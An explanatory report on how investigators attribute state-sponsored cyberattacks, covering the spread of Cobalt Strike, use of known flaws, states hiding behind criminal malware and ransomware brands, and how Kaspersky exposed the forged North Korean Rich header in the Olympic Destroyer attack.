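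Some state groups also use free, open-source programs. Recorded Future reports that Chinese state-sponsored groups have used QuasarRAT and SparkRAT, which both give an intruder remote control of a machine. It links QuasarRAT and another program, Xeno RAT, to North Korean groups. Anyone can modify open-source code, and many variants are in circulation, but defenders can read the code too, which can make the programs easier to detect. China-linked groups have probably added these programs without giving up Cobalt Strike, since Recorded Future still listed four such groups as users of Cobalt Strike's most common profile in March 2026.

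### How common Cobalt Strike still is

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for its clients, has tracked Cobalt Strike's share of its cases since 2020. The figures in the table come from its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) and count investigations in which Mandiant found Beacon.

| Year | Share of investigations with Beacon | Action against illegal copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | |
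| 2021 | 28% | |
| 2022 | 15% | |
| 2023 | 10% | In March, a US court allowed Microsoft, the program's owner Fortra and a healthcare security body to disrupt servers running illegal copies |
| 2024 | 5% | In mid-year, police forces and companies took down 593 addresses |
| 2025 | 2% | |

Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the 2024 operation, says police and companies acted against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. They had taken down 593 of the instances by the end of the week.

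Beacon's share had nearly halved in 2022, before the court order, so the crackdown can't explain why the decline began. It may have kept the decline going. The share fell by a third in 2023, by half in 2024 and by about 60% in 2025, but with percentages this small, a few cases could change these rates a lot. In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It did not explain how it counted them, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

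No single program has taken Cobalt Strike's place. The malware that Mandiant saw most often in 2025 appeared in only 3.2% of its investigations, and Cobalt Strike's Beacon still came fourth. In ransomware cases, Mandiant found legitimate and commercial tools much more often than malware. It also found the backdoor from AdaptixC2, a publicly available testing kit, in 5% of those cases. Attackers still use shared software, but their use is now spread across more programs.

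Recorded Future found that Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the command-and-control servers it linked to attack-testing tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. This seems to contradict Mandiant's figures, but Recorded Future counts servers on the internet, whereas Mandiant counts break-ins that its clients asked it to investigate. A server can be online without anyone using it in a successful attack, and some belong to legitimate testers. Recorded Future also compares Cobalt Strike only with similar kits, and it attributes part of the drop to now tracking more kits. In the first half of 2026, Cobalt Strike was still one of the ten malware families most often submitted to the company for analysis, according to its *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026).

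Mandiant's series mixes criminal and state intrusions, so it can't show whether state actors gave up Cobalt Strike as quickly as criminals did. That comparison would have been a useful test of whether states were using Cobalt Strike as a disguise.

### Known flaws and zero-days

State actors often save effort on breaking in, too. Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, collected data on 352 campaigns by 86 hacking groups between January 2008 and January 2020 from more than 500 public technical reports and blog posts. Two researchers independently extracted the date, the flaws exploited and the method of entry from each report, and a third settled their disagreements.

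They found that 162 of the 352 campaigns exploited at least one software flaw. In 119 of those, every flaw was already listed in the US national vulnerability database when the attackers used it. The other 43 campaigns (27% of those that exploited flaws and 12% of the total) used at least one flaw before it was listed. The number that used true zero-days may be a little lower, because the category also includes flaws that the maker had fixed but the database had not yet published. Most of the campaigns with no recorded flaw relied on emails to chosen victims.

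Counting flaws instead of campaigns gives a different impression. Of the 118 distinct flaws the researchers identified, attackers had first exploited roughly 40% before the flaws were made public. A zero-day can begin as one group's secret and become a common method once it is public. Mandiant saw this happen in 2025 with a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform large companies use to run their business software. At least four groups probably exploited it before SAP released a fix. Six more did so afterwards, including several suspected Chinese espionage groups.

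Known flaws remain useful to attackers because organisations are slow to fix them. Di Tizio and colleagues simulated how a company would have fared against campaigns that exploited any of five widely used programs. If the company had installed every update a month late, 58% to 64% of the campaigns could have got in. If it had installed every update immediately, the figure could have been as low as 22%. An attacker who faces a slow company has little reason to use a zero-day.

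The figures are not purely for state campaigns, because the researchers started from MITRE's list of groups, which includes some criminals, such as FIN8. They also include only published cases, which could skew the count of zero-days either way. Attacks with zero-days are harder to notice, but a company that catches one has a strong incentive to publicise it. In up to 38 of the campaigns with no recorded flaw, the reports did not establish how the attackers got in.

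Recorded Future describes similar cases from early 2026. A China-linked group called SHADOW-EARTH-053 exploited a 2021 flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server, and Recorded Future associated Mimikatz with the attack. Another campaign, which it calls StrikeShark, paired the same six programs, including Cobalt Strike, with thirteen flaws dating from 2016 to 2025.

### Disguise or convenience?

An intruder may want to avoid being noticed, or may expect to be noticed and want somebody else to get the blame. Discussions of disguise often mix up these two goals. Changing a well-known tool helps an intruder avoid notice, because scanners look for the standard version, but the changes can become a signature, as they did for TIN WOODLAWN. Leaving the tool unchanged makes it harder to tell one user from another, but easier to detect the tool.

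A group that wanted to pass for a criminal would avoid distinctive code and copy the settings criminals favour, even when these were easier to detect, whereas a group that cared only about convenience would change only what was getting it caught. TIN WOODLAWN and the SolarWinds attackers behaved more like the second kind. They took a ready-made program and put their effort into not being noticed. APT41's use of the trial version is hard to reconcile with a careful plan to hide. Anyone could get a trial copy, so using one could have helped to obscure who the user was, but the simpler explanation is that it was easy to get and worked well enough.

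The choice of the jQuery profile is harder to interpret. The profile hides traffic among ordinary web browsing, makes a state look like the many criminals who use it, and comes ready-made. A China-linked group could have chosen it for any of these reasons, and we would need to look at the groups' other choices to tell which one mattered. For example, if a group used distinctive software against most victims but switched to criminals' favourite settings against targets where exposure would cause a diplomatic crisis, that would suggest it wanted to look like a criminal group.

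Analysts who explain the popularity of shared tools seldom mention misdirecting blame. Recorded Future attributes Cobalt Strike's lasting success to its ease of use, its range of functions, attackers' familiarity with it, the difficulty of detecting and removing it, and the long availability of its leaked code. Mandiant writes that criminal and espionage groups alike abuse legitimate tools and built-in programs to reduce the chances of detection. Criminals use shared tools heavily even though they have no need to disguise themselves as criminals, so the tools must have other advantages, and these would be enough to attract a state. Disguise could still be an extra motive, but establishing it would take evidence specific to the state group.

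Convenience could also explain why states sometimes write their own software. Mandiant investigated several 2025 intrusions in which a China-linked group, UNC6201, put a custom backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network appliances that cannot run the usual monitoring software. Kits built mainly for Windows computers are less useful on such machines. The group wrote new code for this difficult step, then used valid passwords to reach other systems.

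Internal documents would be better evidence of motive than any of this. An instruction to use criminals' tools so that investigators would blame criminals would establish disguise in that case, and a memo comparing the cost of a cracked kit with that of a new one would point to convenience. Secureworks describes how a program's wide use can give an attacker anonymity, but does not say why TIN WOODLAWN chose the program. The stock profile that Recorded Future found among Chinese groups and criminals also leaves the motive unknown, though the effect on investigators is clear in both cases.

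Whatever a state's reason for using shared tools, they can make its hackers harder to tell from criminals. Of the 288 hacking groups that Mandiant encountered in 2025, it judged that 41% were after money and 16% were engaged in espionage. It could not determine the motives of another 37%. If groups of both known kinds used Cobalt Strike equally often, finding it would leave the odds unchanged, at about five to two in favour of a group that wants money. Even a financial motive would not rule out a state, because Mandiant's count of groups after money includes six that were stealing for the North Korean government.

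## When do states work through criminal malware or pose as ransomware gangs?

A state that uses Cobalt Strike shares a tool with criminals. Some states go further and take over machines that criminals have infected, enlist the criminals themselves, or copy their ransom notes and brand names. Microsoft's *Escalating Cyber Threats Demand Stronger Global Defense and Cooperation* (2024) reports that between July 2023 and June 2024 state hackers stole for money, enlisted criminals to spy (particularly on the Ukrainian military) and used the password-stealing programs that criminals favour. Occasionally, hackers also pose as a state.

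Investigators mislabeled many of these cases at first. They changed their minds for a variety of reasons, and some cases fit no single label.

### Spies on machines that criminals had infected

Amadey is a program that criminals rent out. It infects a machine, sends back a description of it and fetches whatever the customer wants to install next. Microsoft tracks some of this activity as Storm-1919, which usually ends with the installation of XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's processor, so an Amadey infection normally looks like a nuisance.

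In March and April 2024, Microsoft saw Amadey bots on machines associated with the Ukrainian military download a script that contacted a server run by Secret Blizzard, a group that CISA places in Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) and other companies call Turla. The group then put a small survey program on machines that interested it, such as those connecting through Starlink, the satellite service common among Ukrainian front-line units. If a machine still looked useful, the group installed its own backdoor, Tavdig, and used that to install another, KazuarV2.

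The custom backdoors pointed to spies, but Microsoft saw the backdoors only weeks or months after Amadey arrived, because its antivirus program was switched off on several of the machines at the time. Anyone who had found Amadey in the meantime and looked no further would have correctly reported a criminal infection but missed the spies.

Microsoft could not establish how Secret Blizzard got hold of the bots. The group may have rented them like any other customer, or it may have broken into the criminals' control panels, which would make the criminals its victims too. The script had to include the address of a separate Secret Blizzard server, which could mean that the group did not directly control Amadey's servers.

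Secret Blizzard often works through other hackers' tools. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that in seven years it used the tools or infrastructure of at least six other groups, some criminal and some state-sponsored. Microsoft judged that it did so only for espionage, mainly to reach valuable machines, so any disguise may have been a by-product. Microsoft also thought the method was less useful against well-defended networks, where defenders are more likely to catch one of the two intruders and then remove both.

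State groups can also pass access to criminals. Aqua Blizzard, another group linked to the FSB, gained lasting access to 34 Ukrainian devices and then apparently handed them to a criminal gang, Storm-0593, which deployed Cobalt Strike, according to TechTarget's account of Microsoft's 2024 findings. An investigator who arrived after the handover could easily have attributed the whole intrusion to the gang. Only someone who had watched the devices earlier would have known that a state group had broken in first.

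Microsoft had less evidence about Storm-2049, a suspected criminal group that broke into at least 50 Ukrainian military devices in June 2024. NTD's *Russia, China Enlist Cyber Gangs to Target US and Allies* reports that Microsoft saw no financial incentive and inferred that the hackers were probably working for the Russian side. The inference rested on the choice of victims, because the group used XWorm and Remcos, two remote-control programs popular with criminals. That reasoning makes sense for military devices in wartime, but it would be weak for a company, whose data somebody might want to buy.

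### Wipers with ransom notes

On 27 June 2017, computers across Ukraine, and soon at companies such as Maersk and Merck, restarted and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Some of the code came from Petya, ransomware that criminals had used since 2016, and the first reports described a new Petya outbreak. Researchers soon doubted this. Ransomware normally shows each victim a code from which the gang can work out the right decryption key, but the code on these screens was random, so even the attackers could not have used it to restore anything. Victims also had to write to a single email address, which its provider shut down the same day.

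The malware became known as NotPetya, and within a day or two researchers reclassified it from ransomware to a wiper, software that destroys data. This did not identify the attackers, because a badly written criminal program would also fail to decrypt files. The way it spread was better evidence of their interests, because they had tampered with an update of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used for their taxes. The British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, and the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020.

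Microsoft recognised WhisperGate as fake ransomware about as quickly. It found the malware on Ukrainian machines on 13 January 2022 and reported two days later that the ransom note, which demanded $10,000 in bitcoin, was a ruse. The malware overwrote the part of the disk that a computer reads when it starts and had no way to restore it, and a companion program overwrote files. The note also differed from those of criminal gangs, which by then rarely stated a price and a payment address in the note itself and usually gave each victim an identifying code to quote. WhisperGate's victims got no code, and Microsoft saw the same payment address every time.

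Identifying the attacker again took longer. In January 2022 Microsoft found no notable links to any group it knew, and it attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence only in 2023. Both ransom notes failed as disguises within days, but that may have been long enough, since the malware did its damage immediately.

Iranian hackers have used the same trick. The *Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from NCC Group, a British security company, dates their use of it to 2020 and 2021, when some of them reportedly passed off wipers as ransomware. NCC Group says these hackers included MuddyWater, a group that works for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security.

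### Espionage under a ransomware name

In early 2026 the security company Rapid7 investigated a break-in that looked like the work of Chaos, a "ransomware-as-a-service" gang. Such gangs supply the ransomware and a website for publishing stolen data, and outside partners called affiliates carry out the break-ins.

Rapid7's *Muddying the Tracks* (2026) describes how the intruders contacted employees through Microsoft Teams and persuaded them to share their screens. They had the employees type passwords into text files and register the intruders' devices for multi-factor authentication on the employees' accounts. They then installed remote-access programs, copied data, and emailed employees a link for negotiating a ransom. The Chaos leak site had a matching entry that withheld the victim's name, as is usual on that site. The method of entry also fitted Chaos, whose affiliates often pose as IT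 support and talk employees into granting remote access.

A later email told recipients to look on their desktops for a note with login details for a private chat. Rapid7 searched every machine and found no such note, and the intruders had apparently not encrypted any files. The program that installed their backdoor had a digital signature in the name of Donald Gay, which other companies had found on MuddyWater's malware. It also contacted a server that researchers had already tied to the group. Rapid7 concluded with moderate confidence that MuddyWater was responsible and that money was unlikely to be its main aim.

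The missing encryption is weak evidence, because criminals can extort money with stolen data alone. NCC Group's report on May 2026 lists a case at the software company Grafana, where intruders downloaded source code and the company refused to pay a ransom.

The name on the signature is weak evidence too. Check Point Research's *Iranian MOIS Actors & the Cyber Crime Connection* (2026) found signatures in the names of Donald Gay and Amy Cherne on both MuddyWater's malware and CastleLoader, which many criminal customers use. Check Point suspected that MuddyWater and the criminals had bought the certificates used to make these signatures from the same source. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal business that signs malware for other criminals.

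Rapid7 could have made a stronger argument from the file itself than from the name "Donald Gay". Check Point had published the hash of the identical program two months earlier and listed it as MuddyWater's. The name appeared on several certificates, and in Check Point's list the one in Rapid7's case signed only MuddyWater's software.

Rapid7 also thought an inexperienced developer had written the backdoor. It hid some of its suspicious features but left others in plain text, so victims' security software could detect it. Malware from an intelligence ministry's hackers can evidently look like a beginner's work.

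The intruders later published the stolen data on the Chaos leak site, and the victim confirmed it was genuine. Rapid7 suggested that the extortion may have kept defenders busy while the remote-access programs stayed in place. The intruders couldn't have posted on the site just by imitating the gang. Either someone with access to it helped them or they had an affiliate's account. NCC Group writes that MuddyWater seems to be either joining ransomware operations or impersonating their affiliates.

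In an earlier case, state hackers seem to have joined a ransomware gang. In October 2025 attackers stole data from Shamir Medical Center in Israel and demanded a ransom. The hospital appeared on the leak site of Qilin, a leading ransomware-as-a-service gang, and early reports attributed the attack to it. Israeli officials later blamed Iranian hackers. Check Point thinks the hackers were probably working as Qilin affiliates, which gave them useful tools as well as cover. Rapid7 links the attack to MuddyWater and suggests that the publicity may have led the group to switch ransomware brands.

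In *The Water Is So Muddy That You Can't See Clearly*, the researcher k3yp0d (2026) used SentinelOne data to identify two patterns linking the Iranian group MuddyWater to Tsundere, a criminal botnet. Some Tsundere infections led to activity from servers MuddyWater was known to use. In other cases, MuddyWater gained access with its own malicious documents, and its operators then installed Tsundere by hand. Tsundere's author had offered the source code for sale on a criminal forum, but a single purchase would not easily explain both patterns. k3yp0d sees a strong connection between MuddyWater and the criminals but does not think they are the same group, and calls this conclusion a personal opinion.

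Check Point warned that such mixtures had already led researchers to lump unrelated attacks together. ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026) found that MuddyWater resumed operations between April and September 2026 after a quieter period, mostly against targets in Israel.

Unlike the attackers in the Chaos case, ChamelGang, a suspected Chinese espionage group, did encrypt its victims' files. In 2022, ransomware called CatB hit the Presidency of Brazil and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, a major hospital, and nobody publicly named the attacker. Milenkoski and Vögele attributed both attacks to ChamelGang in *ChamelGang & Friends* in 2024. GBHackers reports that they relied on similarities with other ChamelGang break-ins in the code, malware traces and the way the attackers prepared their files, and a single victim could not have made that comparison.

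Milenkoski and Vögele give several reasons why spies might use ransomware, including money, disruption, distraction, shifting blame and removing evidence. Removing evidence requires no deception, because an intruder who encrypts a server also encrypts its logs, and the victim's staff may wipe what remains when they rebuild it. They also studied attacks on 37 organisations in which intruders locked victims' disks with BitLocker, which is part of Windows, or a commercial equivalent, but could not determine who was responsible.

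The Record's headline, *Suspected Chinese gov't hackers used ransomware as cover in attacks*, gives cover as the motive, but finding CatB on a network doesn't show which of these motives ChamelGang had.

### Hackers with two sources of income

The Chinese group APT41 at first looked like a criminal operation. FireEye reported in 2019 that its members had been hacking video game companies since about 2012, often to steal or generate in-game currency to sell. From about 2014 the group also spied on targets that suited the Chinese government, such as healthcare and telecoms companies. The label changed because the two sets of attacks overlapped. In its thefts, the group used malware that FireEye normally saw only in espionage, and it did much of its work against game companies late at night, as if after a day job.

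FireEye concluded that APT41 both spied for the Chinese state and committed crimes for profit. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese men over attacks linked to the group on more than 100 organisations. The charges covered the theft of source code and customer data as well as ransomware and cryptocurrency mining. Prosecutors said that one of the men had boasted of his connections to China's Ministry of State Security. On this evidence, an analyst could be confident from the malware that APT41 was behind a break-in and still not know whether the government had ordered it.

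North Korean hackers differ because they steal largely for the government. The security company Duo notes that hacking for money is common among the country's state groups. In 2021, hackers encrypted the servers of a hospital in Kansas, which paid about $100,000 in bitcoin and told the FBI. The FBI identified ransomware it had not seen before, called Maui, and traced the payment to money launderers in China. In July 2024 the Justice Department charged a man it said worked for North Korean military intelligence. Prosecutors said his group spent ransom money on servers it used to hack American defence and technology companies.

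The hospital break-in was ordinary extortion. The hackers wanted the money and could restore the files, so examining the ransom note, however closely, would not have shown it to be fake. Investigators traced the payments to the state.

A single attack can also serve both purposes. Microsoft found that North Korean hackers had used new ransomware, FakePenny, against aerospace and defence organisations after copying their sensitive data. Microsoft took this as a sign that the hackers wanted both intelligence and money. An investigator called in when the files were locked would see the extortion first and might never ask what the hackers had copied beforehand.

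The North Korean hackers are state actors even when they extort a hospital. APT41's members are harder to classify, because they acted as criminals when they sold game currency for their own profit and as state actors at other times, using much the same software.

### A criminal infection with a Pakistani flag

In September 2026, a researcher at the Indian security company K7 reported a case with the roles reversed. *From KMS Auto to Scareware* (Sudhan, 2026) traces an infection that began when someone ran KMS Auto, a tool for activating Microsoft products without a licence. The cryptocurrency miner XMRig arrived next, followed several hours later by ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-support program. The attacker then added MeshAgent, another remote-control program.

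The last program changed the wallpaper to a Pakistani flag, covered the screen with a warning and left a ransom note. Its file details included the name APT36, a group aligned with the Pakistani state that spies on military and diplomatic targets and is also called Transparent Tribe. A victim who believed what was on the screen would have reported a state ransomware attack.

That report would have been wrong on both counts. According to IntelFusions' *Fake APT36 ransomware locks screens but encrypts nothing* (2026), K7 found that the program encrypted nothing. The note contained no price, deadline, payment address or means of contact. K7 also saw no sign that the attacker had targeted a particular organisation or stolen data, and spies don't usually identify themselves with flags. It called the evidence for APT36 inconclusive and thought a hoax or minor prank more likely.

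K7 did not say who was responsible. The best guess is a criminal, because the miner was the only component that obviously earned anyone money, but somebody else could have used the same access to add the flag. The forgery was crude, consisting of a name, a picture and some text. The makers of Olympic Destroyer, malware that struck the 2018 Winter Olympics, planted false technical evidence that took experts far more work to dismiss.

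Without the flag, the software in this case would not help identify the attacker, because similar software has appeared in cases involving state hackers. Russian military hackers have spread malware in Ukraine through fake Microsoft activation tools. The criminals whose bots Secret Blizzard used were also installing XMRig, and MuddyWater used remote-support programs for years. K7 had to rely instead on what the attacker did with the access, which was very little as far as K7 could see.

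### Disguise and real overlap

NotPetya, WhisperGate and the fake APT36 ransomware posed as the work of criminals, but investigators who looked closely could find that the payment system didn't work or that the program encrypted nothing. In such cases, an analyst with complete logs and a copy of the malware can reject the criminal label, even if finding the right one takes intelligence from other sources.

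Better evidence helps much less with APT41 or the Maui hackers. Investigators eventually had names, and in the Kansas case a money trail, but they still found a mix of criminal and state work. The same people do both kinds of work, or one theft pays for the other, so even a perfect record of the victim's network would show the same mixture.

In the Amadey infections, forensics could separate the criminals' bot from Secret Blizzard's backdoors. This mattered because a victim who removed only the bot would have left the backdoors in place. But evidence on the victim's machine could not show whether the criminals had sold their access or lost it.

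MuddyWater's extortion under the Chaos name was a disguise if its hackers tricked their way onto the gang's leak site. But if they signed up as affiliates and shared any proceeds, they really were part of a criminal business while working for an intelligence ministry. The best evidence would be Chaos's own records of who held the account and who got paid, and police sometimes obtain such records. In July 2025, police disrupted the infrastructure of BlackSuit, another ransomware gang, and Rapid7 thinks former BlackSuit members probably make up much of Chaos.

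Victims have to act long before then, and their attacker is still more likely to be an ordinary criminal than a state. NCC Group (2026) counted 749 ransomware attacks worldwide in May 2026, and few publicly known cases have had a state behind them. Matt Hull, a vice-president at NCC Group, advises victims to consider an attacker's behaviour and aims as well as the name on the ransom demand. Misidentifying the attacker can also send the case to the wrong agency. Milenkoski and Vögele point out that local police usually handle ransomware, and that if they don't share what they find with intelligence agencies, a spying operation can be recorded as a failed extortion.

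## How did Olympic Destroyer frame North Korea?

The makers of NotPetya tried to pass off a state's attack as a crime. Seven months later, according to the American and British governments, the same Russian military unit tried to pass off another attack as North Korea's. The unit attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, with malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer. The attackers had copied a technical trace from North Korean hackers' software into their own, so an analyst who trusted it would have blamed the wrong state. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky exposed the copying within a month. Identifying the attackers took other evidence, much of which governments have never published.

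### The evening of 9 February 2018

Around the start of the ceremony, the stadium's Wi-Fi failed, internet-connected televisions in the main press centre stopped working and the official website went offline, IBTimes UK reported. The South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018) reported that many spectators couldn't print their tickets, which left empty seats. Cisco Talos' *Olympic Destroyer Takes Aim at Winter Olympics* noted that, according to officials, only non-critical systems had failed and recovery took about 12 hours.

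The malware also hit a ski resort in Pyeongchang county. A hotel there let Kaspersky examine an infected server, and Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* traces the resort's outbreak to the machine that ran its lifts and gates, which stopped working. The resort was not an official venue, but the researchers concluded that the attackers had chosen that machine on purpose. They also found signs of break-ins at a second ski hotel, a supplier of automation software to ski resorts, and the French IT company Atos.

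Olympic Destroyer was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. On each computer it collected saved passwords, added them to a list it carried, and used the list with PsExec, the administrators' tool, to reach the next computer. Another component, the wiper, spent an hour overwriting files in shared network folders. It then cleared logs, deleted backups, switched off Windows services and restarted the computer, which then failed to start up properly.

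The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) later put the number of affected computers in the thousands. The organising committee used only 30 of them, so nearly all belonged to an IT contractor that prosecutors did not name. The attackers could have done much more damage, because they held administrator accounts, but the malware that Kaspersky examined did not destroy files on the computers' own disks.

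### One program, three suspects

Security companies compared the code with known malware and within days found similarities to the work of hackers from three countries. On 12 February Intezer, an Israeli company that specialises in finding reused code, announced links to Chinese groups. Two days later Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) listed small overlaps with the Lazarus Group, North Korean state hackers known for robbing banks, but did not name a culprit. Cisco Talos had noticed that the malware worked rather like NotPetya, which pointed to Russia.

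At the end of February Cisco Talos reviewed the similarities and found none of them conclusive. The table combines its findings with Kaspersky's.

| Suspect | Resemblance | Why it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea (Lazarus) | The malware looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and Lazarus had used similar names, including evtchk.bat, in a 2016 bank theft in Bangladesh | The names were in a published report |
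| North Korea (Lazarus) | The wiper overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as a Lazarus wiper did | A published report also described this routine |
| North Korea (Lazarus) | Both unlocked a hidden program with a password | Lazarus used passwords of 30 or more characters and kept them out of the malware, whereas this one was "123" and written into the code |
| China (APT3) | 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing program that APT3 had used | Both programs drew on Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
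| China (APT10) | One function for making encryption keys matched a function that Intezer had seen only in APT10's malware | It was a single function, though Cisco Talos thought it might be a genuine slip |
| Russia (NotPetya) | Both stole passwords with code based on Mimikatz, spread with PsExec and cleared logs in similar ways | The tools and methods were public, and Kaspersky found many differences in the code |

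Recorded Future explained that software can measure exactly how many bytes two programs share, but a person has to decide how much sharing matters. An analyst who sets the threshold low enough can make a coherent case for blaming any of the three countries. The company already suspected that someone had planted some of the overlaps to confuse researchers.

If the later charges are right, the similarities to NotPetya correctly pointed to Russia. But that evidence was no stronger than the evidence against China or North Korea, so an analyst who named Russia from the code alone would have been right only by luck.

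Microsoft also misidentified some of the code. Its security team announced that Olympic Destroyer contained EternalRomance, a leaked attack program that NotPetya had also used, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later. Cisco Talos found that the malware loaded pieces of a public demonstration of EternalBlue, a related program, but never used them. The programmers could have planted them to mislead investigators, or left them behind after abandoning a feature. In March, after Microsoft's correction, SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated False Flags Planted in Olympic Destroyer Malware* still reported that the malware spread with EternalRomance.

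### What a Rich header records

Kaspersky found a much better match in a part of the file that malware analysts had rarely studied.

Programmers usually write a program as several source files. A compiler turns each file into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into one program. Microsoft's linker also adds a small block near the start of the program, which analysts call the Rich header after the four letters that mark its end. Microsoft has never documented the block, but researchers have worked out how to read it.

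The block lists the tools used to build the program. As Kaspersky explains, each entry identifies a tool, gives its version and counts the items it produced. Three source files written in C++, for example, result in an entry for the C++ compiler with a count of three. Two programs with exactly the same list were probably built with the same setup, and so perhaps by the same people. But Windows ignores the list, so someone can replace it without breaking the program.

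### How Kaspersky exposed the forgery

On 13 February, four days after the attack, Kaspersky found that Olympic Destroyer's wiper had exactly the same Rich header as a wiper from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus that attacks banks. No other file in Kaspersky's collection, harmless or malicious, had that header. The two wipers also overwrote files in much the same way, though Bluenoroff's then renamed and deleted them.

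Kaspersky has given two accounts of its reaction. In the technical account, the researchers thought the match was too good to be true and suspected a false flag from the beginning. But *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), a Kaspersky press release, says they tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then changed their minds when other evidence from the hotel didn't fit. Some of the team were probably more suspicious than others. Either way, Kaspersky did not publicly accuse North Korea.

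The researchers then checked the parts list against the program. The list was typical of a small program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from 1998, from three C++ source files and some slightly newer Windows libraries. The Bluenoroff wiper matched that description. But Olympic Destroyer's wiper referred to a Windows component, mscoree.dll, that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and its start-up code was a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Microsoft's linker would have listed the 2010 tools, but they were missing from the list, which also included Visual Studio 6 parts that weren't in the file.

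As a further test, the researchers reconstructed the wiper's source code from the finished program and built it with Visual Studio 2010. The result was almost identical to the wiper, except that its header was completely different. For example, the new header listed 58 items from the 2010 version of the C compiler, while the wiper's header listed 11 from the Visual Studio 6 version. The researchers concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the Bluenoroff header into the wiper.

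They then found another copy of the wiper, which someone in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its header appeared genuine. It also shut computers down immediately instead of after the usual hour, and its build time was 10:42:19 GMT, more than an hour and a half after the attack on the hotels. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had rushed out a faster version before the ceremony began and had forgotten to fake the header.

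The 2020 indictment supports this indirectly. Prosecutors wrote that the attackers launched the wiper on the IT contractor's network at about 7:42 pm Korean time (10:42 GMT). Build times are easy to falsify, and the prosecutors may have drawn on the same file. But if both times are right, the attackers launched this copy almost as soon as they built it, which would help explain the slip.

### Copied, but by whom?

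Anyone with the two wipers can repeat Kaspersky's comparison, so accepting the finding doesn't require trusting a Russian company about an attack that others blamed on Russia. But the comparison shows only that someone copied a header from a Bluenoroff file onto a program built with different tools.

The forgery alone doesn't rule out North Korea, because Lazarus could have put its own old header on a new program, expecting investigators to discover the mismatch and look elsewhere. Kaspersky thought this double bluff unlikely, because attackers can't easily judge how skilled the investigators will be. The researchers also saw no reason for North Korea to attack a ceremony that Kim Jong Un's sister was attending, and the weak password "123" didn't fit Lazarus's habits.

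Those are good arguments, but they concern motive and habit, which are harder to be certain about than the contents of a file. Still, Igor Soumenkov, one of the researchers, told a conference that "we have 100% confidence this is not Lazarus Group", according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* (2018). The press release was more cautious about who was responsible and called accurate attribution "still an open question".

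### Following the servers and the emails

Kaspersky looked for other leads in the hotel's network records and found connections to a command-and-control server in Argentina. The Bulgarian reseller that had supplied the server helped the investigators. The buyer had ordered it on 10 October 2017, probably under a false name, using an encrypted email service and a Norwegian IP address. That address belonged to NordVPN, which hides its customers' locations. A domain name that seemed to be connected led to a hosting company called MonoVM and a small network in Kazakhstan, but Kaspersky could trace it no further.

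The researchers noticed that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also known as APT28 and Fancy Bear, had used both NordVPN and MonoVM. That is weak evidence, because anyone with bitcoin can buy either service. Vitaly Kamluk, who led Kaspersky's research team for the Asia-Pacific region, told Dark Reading that the researchers were not attributing the attack to Sofacy.

The phishing emails proved more useful. Since December 2017, researchers had been seeing Olympic-themed emails with Word documents full of gibberish. Clicking "enable content" in a document installed a backdoor. At first, the only obvious connection between these emails and the wiper was their target. Then Kaspersky compared the script in the documents with a backdoor from an Olympic Destroyer victim's network. Both scripts were disguised with the same tool, contacted servers at similar web addresses, and encrypted their messages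 in the same way. One document also contained stray text that mentioned NordVPN.

This connection let researchers follow the group by looking for similar documents, as Check Point Research's *New Strain of Olympic Destroyer Droppers* points out. In May and June 2018 Kaspersky, which called the group Hades, found new documents that closely resembled the earlier ones. It believed the attackers were now targeting financial organisations in Russia and laboratories in Europe and Ukraine that work on preventing chemical and biological threats.

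Those targets made more sense after the indictment. According to prosecutors, in April 2018 Russian officers sent phishing emails to the international chemical weapons watchdog and to the British laboratory that identified the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The dates and named victims differ from Kaspersky's, but both accounts describe attackers interested in chemical weapons. Prosecutors also accused one officer, Anatoliy Kovalev, of phishing Russian property companies and car dealers for what looked like personal profit. That might explain why a Russian military unit would attack businesses at home, although nobody has publicly connected his emails with the ones Kaspersky found.

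### What governments said, and what they showed

In late February 2018, about two weeks after the attack, the Washington Post reported that Russian military spies were responsible, citing two anonymous American officials. The South China Morning Post's version of the story named the unit as the Main Centre for Special Technology, part of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. The officials said GRU hackers had gained access to as many as 300 Olympic computers by early February and had used North Korean internet addresses to mislead investigators.

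Nobody outside the intelligence agencies could check this because, as Schneier (2018) pointed out in *Russians Hacked the Olympics*, the evidence was classified. He also doubted the proposed motive, revenge for the doping ban on Russia's team, because an attacker who framed North Korea seemed more likely to want trouble between the two Koreas and the United States. Kaspersky dismissed articles based on anonymous sources as rumour. Its point about verification was reasonable, but as a Russian company it also had an awkward interest in the question.

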